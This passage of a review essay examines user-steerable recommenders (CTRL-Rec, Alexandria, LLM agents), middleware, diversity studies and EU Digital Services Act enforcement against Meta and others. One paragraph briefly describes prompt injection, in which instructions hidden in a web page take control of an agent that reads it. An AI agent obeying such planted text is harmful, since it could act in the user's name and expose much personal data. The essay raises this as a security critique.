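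The second test involved 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using only genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the filters and a text box, in varying order. Asterisks mark significant differences.

| Measure | Filters and requests | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to control (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.4* |
| Able to express preferences (1–7) | 6.2 | 3.2* |
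| Satisfied with recommendations (1–7) | 5.7 | 4.9* |
| Effort required (1–7) | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% |
| Films already watched | 5% | 15%* |

Participants used the box for things that genres can't capture, such as a mood or a film that friends would enjoy together. One kept her request vague because she didn't want to get exactly what she asked for.

The gain in expressing preferences is unsurprising, since the alternative was two menus. The fall in films already watched is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how participants felt about a new tool. Carroll and colleagues also report that requests did not reduce engagement, but a study of 19 people is too small to rule out a loss. Marking a film as interesting is also a very different measure of engagement from the viewing time and return visits that platforms care about.

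Films are an easier case than news or social media. Language models' training data probably covers most of the films in MovieLens, but a news recommender has to rank articles published that morning. The team considered MIND, the Microsoft news dataset, but its articles were too old to show to participants.

CTRL-Rec scores each item separately, so it also can't handle requests about the list as a whole, such as half from one side and half from the other. A user can get more perspectives unlike her own by asking for them, but she can't ask for a balance.

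### A library of 78 values

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, give people a menu of 78 values instead of a text box. They started with 145 values from six lists, including the one by Stray, Halevy and colleagues. They dropped values that a program can't detect in a single post, which removed "Diversity of Content" and "Control over your recommender", and then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts. The tool still gives users control, but it has no setting for a varied feed.

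Alexandria is a browser extension for X. It collects about 70 posts from the user's feed, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rates how strongly each post expresses every value the user has chosen: 0 for absent, 1 for weak and 2 for strong. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the extension sorts the posts by

score = Σ (strength of the value in the post · the user's weight for it)

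In the larger of two studies, people with the full library gave "Cheerful" an average weight of 0.47 and "Broadminded" 0.23. With those weights, a strongly cheerful post scores 0.94 and a strongly broad-minded one 0.46, so the cheerful post ranks higher. Re-ranking takes five to ten seconds. On a sample of 12 values, the model agreed with human raters about whether a value was present 81% of the time.

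Ten of the 12 people in the first study preferred the full library to a single list. In the second, 257 people used the extension for ten minutes, 44 of them with the full library and the rest with one of the six lists. On average, those with the full library set weights for almost half of the 78 values, and nearly a third of them used even the least popular value. Kolluri and colleagues conclude that people need a large library. But people who are paid to try a tool for ten minutes may adjust many settings they would ignore at home.

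The menu also affected what people asked for. "Equality" had an average weight of 0.50 among people with a single list and 0.07 among those with the full library. The researchers suggest that people with more choice switched to more specific values such as tolerance. If so, a company that chooses the menu has some influence over the feed even when users set every weight themselves.

The extension can only reorder posts that X has already selected, largely for engagement. It also sends those posts to the team's server and to OpenAI without the consent of the people who wrote them. Kolluri and colleagues warn that users might fill their feeds with values that match their politics.

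### The case for personal agents

Both systems still depend on a platform for their items. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, argue for software that would search the web for the user and build a feed from what it finds.

They make four charges against current recommenders:

- They learn what items and people are like from behaviour, so they need constant surveillance.
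- More data makes them more accurate, which favours the largest platforms and concentrates power over attention.
- They infer what people want from what they do, the practice that Brown criticises, and people have no way to click for a healthy public debate.
- They are hard to steer, so people have less control over their own attention.

A language model can read an article and compare it with goals that the user has written down, so it depends much less on records of what millions of people clicked. A small company or a single person could then run a good recommender, and the user could ask why it chose an item and correct it. An agent could also follow the user's friends across several social networks, so she would have less reason to stay on any one of them. Lazar and colleagues think these four faults are worth removing, even though they don't claim that recommenders caused the problems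 of online debate.

The first step of this argument is uncertain. Carroll and colleagues kept the engagement score because people state only a small part of what they want, and the system has to infer the rest from behaviour. Lazar and colleagues reply that recommenders using written profiles have performed about as well as a standard method based on behaviour. An agent could also ask follow-up questions, but that means more work for the user, and Lazar and colleagues admit that there is "no easy solution" to this.

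*AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) describes a modest version of such an agent. It starts from the items a platform recommends beside a film or product, picks a promising one, opens its page and adds the recommendations there to its pool. After eight rounds, it tries to choose ten items that meet the user's instructions. Told to cover many genres, the agent produced film lists that covered an average of 8.9, compared with 5.5 for the simulated platform, and music lists that covered 4.3, compared with 2.5. It met a request for five older and five newer films 68% of the time, while the platform's lists never had that balance.

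This agent can satisfy requests about a whole list, which CTRL-Rec and Alexandria cannot. Sato tested it on existing datasets and found that it follows instructions to diversify. But the study did not ask people whether the lists were good, or measure how many would ask for more diverse ones.

Cost is a drawback. Sato's agent calls a language model nine times for each list, while CTRL-Rec needs one embedding per request. Sato proposes storing recommendations from the user's earlier visits, which would reduce delays and the load on the platform but not the number of calls. Lazar and colleagues expect prices to keep falling.

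Security is harder to dismiss, because someone can hide instructions in a web page to take control of an agent that reads it, which is called a prompt injection attack. Lazar and colleagues concede that no current language model is immune, but consider the threat "not clearly worse than today's status quo". This seems too relaxed, because a bad ranking wastes a user's time, while a hijacked agent could act in her name and would know a great deal about her.

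Agents could also replace dependence on platforms with dependence on AI companies. If a few companies run everyone's agents, they will control what people see and hold plain-language profiles of them. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge this risk and hope that freely available models, running on people's own devices, will prevent it. The existing prototypes already have this dependence, since both Alexandria and Sato's agent rely on GPT models.

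### Competing feed providers

Middleware is an older proposal for weakening the platforms' control. The platform would keep hosting the posts, but users could choose an outside company, newspaper or community to rank them. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama promoted the idea in 2021. *Making Media Pluralism Work in the Age of Algorithms* (Reviglio, 2025) reports that more than 60 organisations and academics supported a version of it in *Le Monde* in September 2024.

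Middleware has made little progress outside Bluesky, which lets people choose feeds that others have built. Lazar and colleagues blame the platforms for refusing to share behavioural data, which outside providers need to match the platforms' rankings. The platforms cite competition and data protection law. The data protection concern is partly justified, because a provider that ranks posts from someone's friends has to process those posts, and the friends did not choose the provider.

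Reviglio doubts that a market of providers would make anyone's feed more diverse. A user could have twenty providers to choose from and pick the one that flatters her views. Reviglio calls this plurality (many suppliers), as opposed to pluralism (people encounter many voices). People may also not know what they are missing, and so have no reason to look for a provider that offers it. A liberal in Helberger's sense would accept this outcome, since the user chose freely.

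### Whether control leads to variety

Lazar and colleagues think the fear of filter bubbles is exaggerated, because people could already isolate themselves in one and most do not. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), Liu, Shivaram and colleagues tested what people do with more control. The study appeared online in July 2026, but the data are from late 2021 and the paper was first published in 2024.

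The 102 participants, all American voters, saw political news from 41 sources, one article at a time, until they had voted 30 articles up or down. Half also had sliders for 11 topics, such as abortion and taxes. The sliders showed, and let people change, how left- or right-wing the recommended articles on each topic were and how much of the feed the topic took up.

Diversity fell in both groups. The researchers measured how evenly the 200 top-ranked articles were spread over five political positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score dropped by 0.17 with sliders and by 0.16 without them.

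The sliders may have had more effect on how partisan the articles were. Among people who began with moderately or very partisan feeds, those with sliders moved about 0.4 points towards the centre on a two-point scale, while those without them hardly moved. Among people with the least partisan feeds, those with sliders moved slightly away from the centre. Liu and colleagues treat these differences between the groups as significant, but none passes the stricter threshold they calculated to allow for multiple tests.

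Part of the loss of diversity may be due to the design of the sliders, each of which set an average position. Someone who wanted both sides on taxes could only move the slider to the middle, which could bring her centrist articles. A feed split equally between the far left and far right scores 0.43 for diversity, while a feed from the centre alone has the same average position but scores 0. The researchers acknowledge that a better interface would let people ask for both sides, though it would be more complicated.

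Participants without sliders also misjudged their own feeds. They at first agreed that they had seen diverse articles, but agreed much less after looking at a chart of what they had read. This supports Reviglio's point that people can't ask for variety if they don't notice it's missing. A chart like this would be easy to add to any feed.

*Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, posted May 2026) reports a longer trial, in which 22 people received film recommendations from a catalogue of 8,807 titles over 53 days. Their viewing histories stayed on their devices, which shared only updates to the model. Participants could switch at any time between standard recommendations and a setting that gave 60% of the list to a range of genres. They clicked on 65.37% of the standard recommendations and 62.07% of those in the diversity setting.

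Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalisation when they have a choice, but the click rates can't establish this because participants chose the setting themselves. Someone might turn on diversity when she is bored with everything, and then click less whatever she sees. The gap could also be due to chance. The trial logged 1,867 recommendations, and even if they were independent and split evenly between the settings, the margin of error would be about 4.4 percentage points. How long people kept each setting on would be a better measure of preference, but the paper does not report it. The films also had no political viewpoint, so the trial has little bearing on whether people want to hear from their opponents.

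### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a legal right to some control over rankings. It has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, with an exception for micro and small companies, according to the European Commission's *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces* (2026). Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Platforms that offer several ways of ranking must let users choose between them directly and easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms to provide, for each recommender, at least one option that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

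These rules guarantee that users can opt out of personalisation, but not that they can steer it. A platform can comply by offering a feed of the newest or most popular posts. It doesn't have to accept requests, offer a choice of values or admit outside providers. A CTRL-Rec feed would probably not satisfy Article 38 by itself, because it still uses a person's past behaviour.

In the most important case so far, the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that this broke Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA. It also found that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy, contrary to Article 25's ban on manipulative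 design. The court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices and make the non-profiled option easy to find.

Meta changed the apps in the Netherlands on 6 January 2026. An appeal court upheld the ruling in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta then went to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law. If Meta wins, Dutch users may get back the old design, which people elsewhere in the EU still have.

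YouTube faces a similar complaint. In March 2026, the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) argued that YouTube makes its non-profiled option counter-intuitive and hard to reach. EDRi (2026) lists the same three articles that Bits of Freedom relied on. EDRi wants an alternative that is easy to reach and genuinely replaces the default.

The European Commission, the main enforcer for the largest platforms, had given no detailed guidance on the choice of feed by July 2026, according to Fabbri. That month, the campaign group The Good Lobby accused it of leaving Article 38 "effectively dormant". This is slightly too strong, since the Commission's investigation of an online shop, announced in February, does cover the non-profiled option. But its best-known cases concern harm to users. It issued preliminary findings on addictive design against TikTok in February and against Facebook and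 Instagram in July. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the TikTok findings, which the company rejects, could lead to a fine of up to 6% of global turnover. In November, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (European Commission) added a finding about "rabbit holes" of videos on subjects such as sadness and body image. The TikTok case concerns how the company assessed and reduced risks, not whether people could choose another feed.

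### The controls people have and how many use them

Large platforms already offer several controls. X lets people mute words, X and Instagram have chronological feeds, and TikTok explains why it recommended a video, though not always accurately. But people find that the effect of "not interested" buttons wears off, as some of Alexandria's participants complained. Uptake is also usually only a few percent.

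There is no good public figure for how many Europeans use the non-profiled feeds that Article 38 requires. In August 2025, the Commission was looking for contractors to find out how often people switch to them.

Meta probably has some of the best data on this. About 4% of users still had the old design until at least mid-March 2026 because, the company said, it was still fixing bugs. If those users were otherwise similar to the rest, comparing the two groups would show how many people keep a non-profiled feed once the app remembers their choice.
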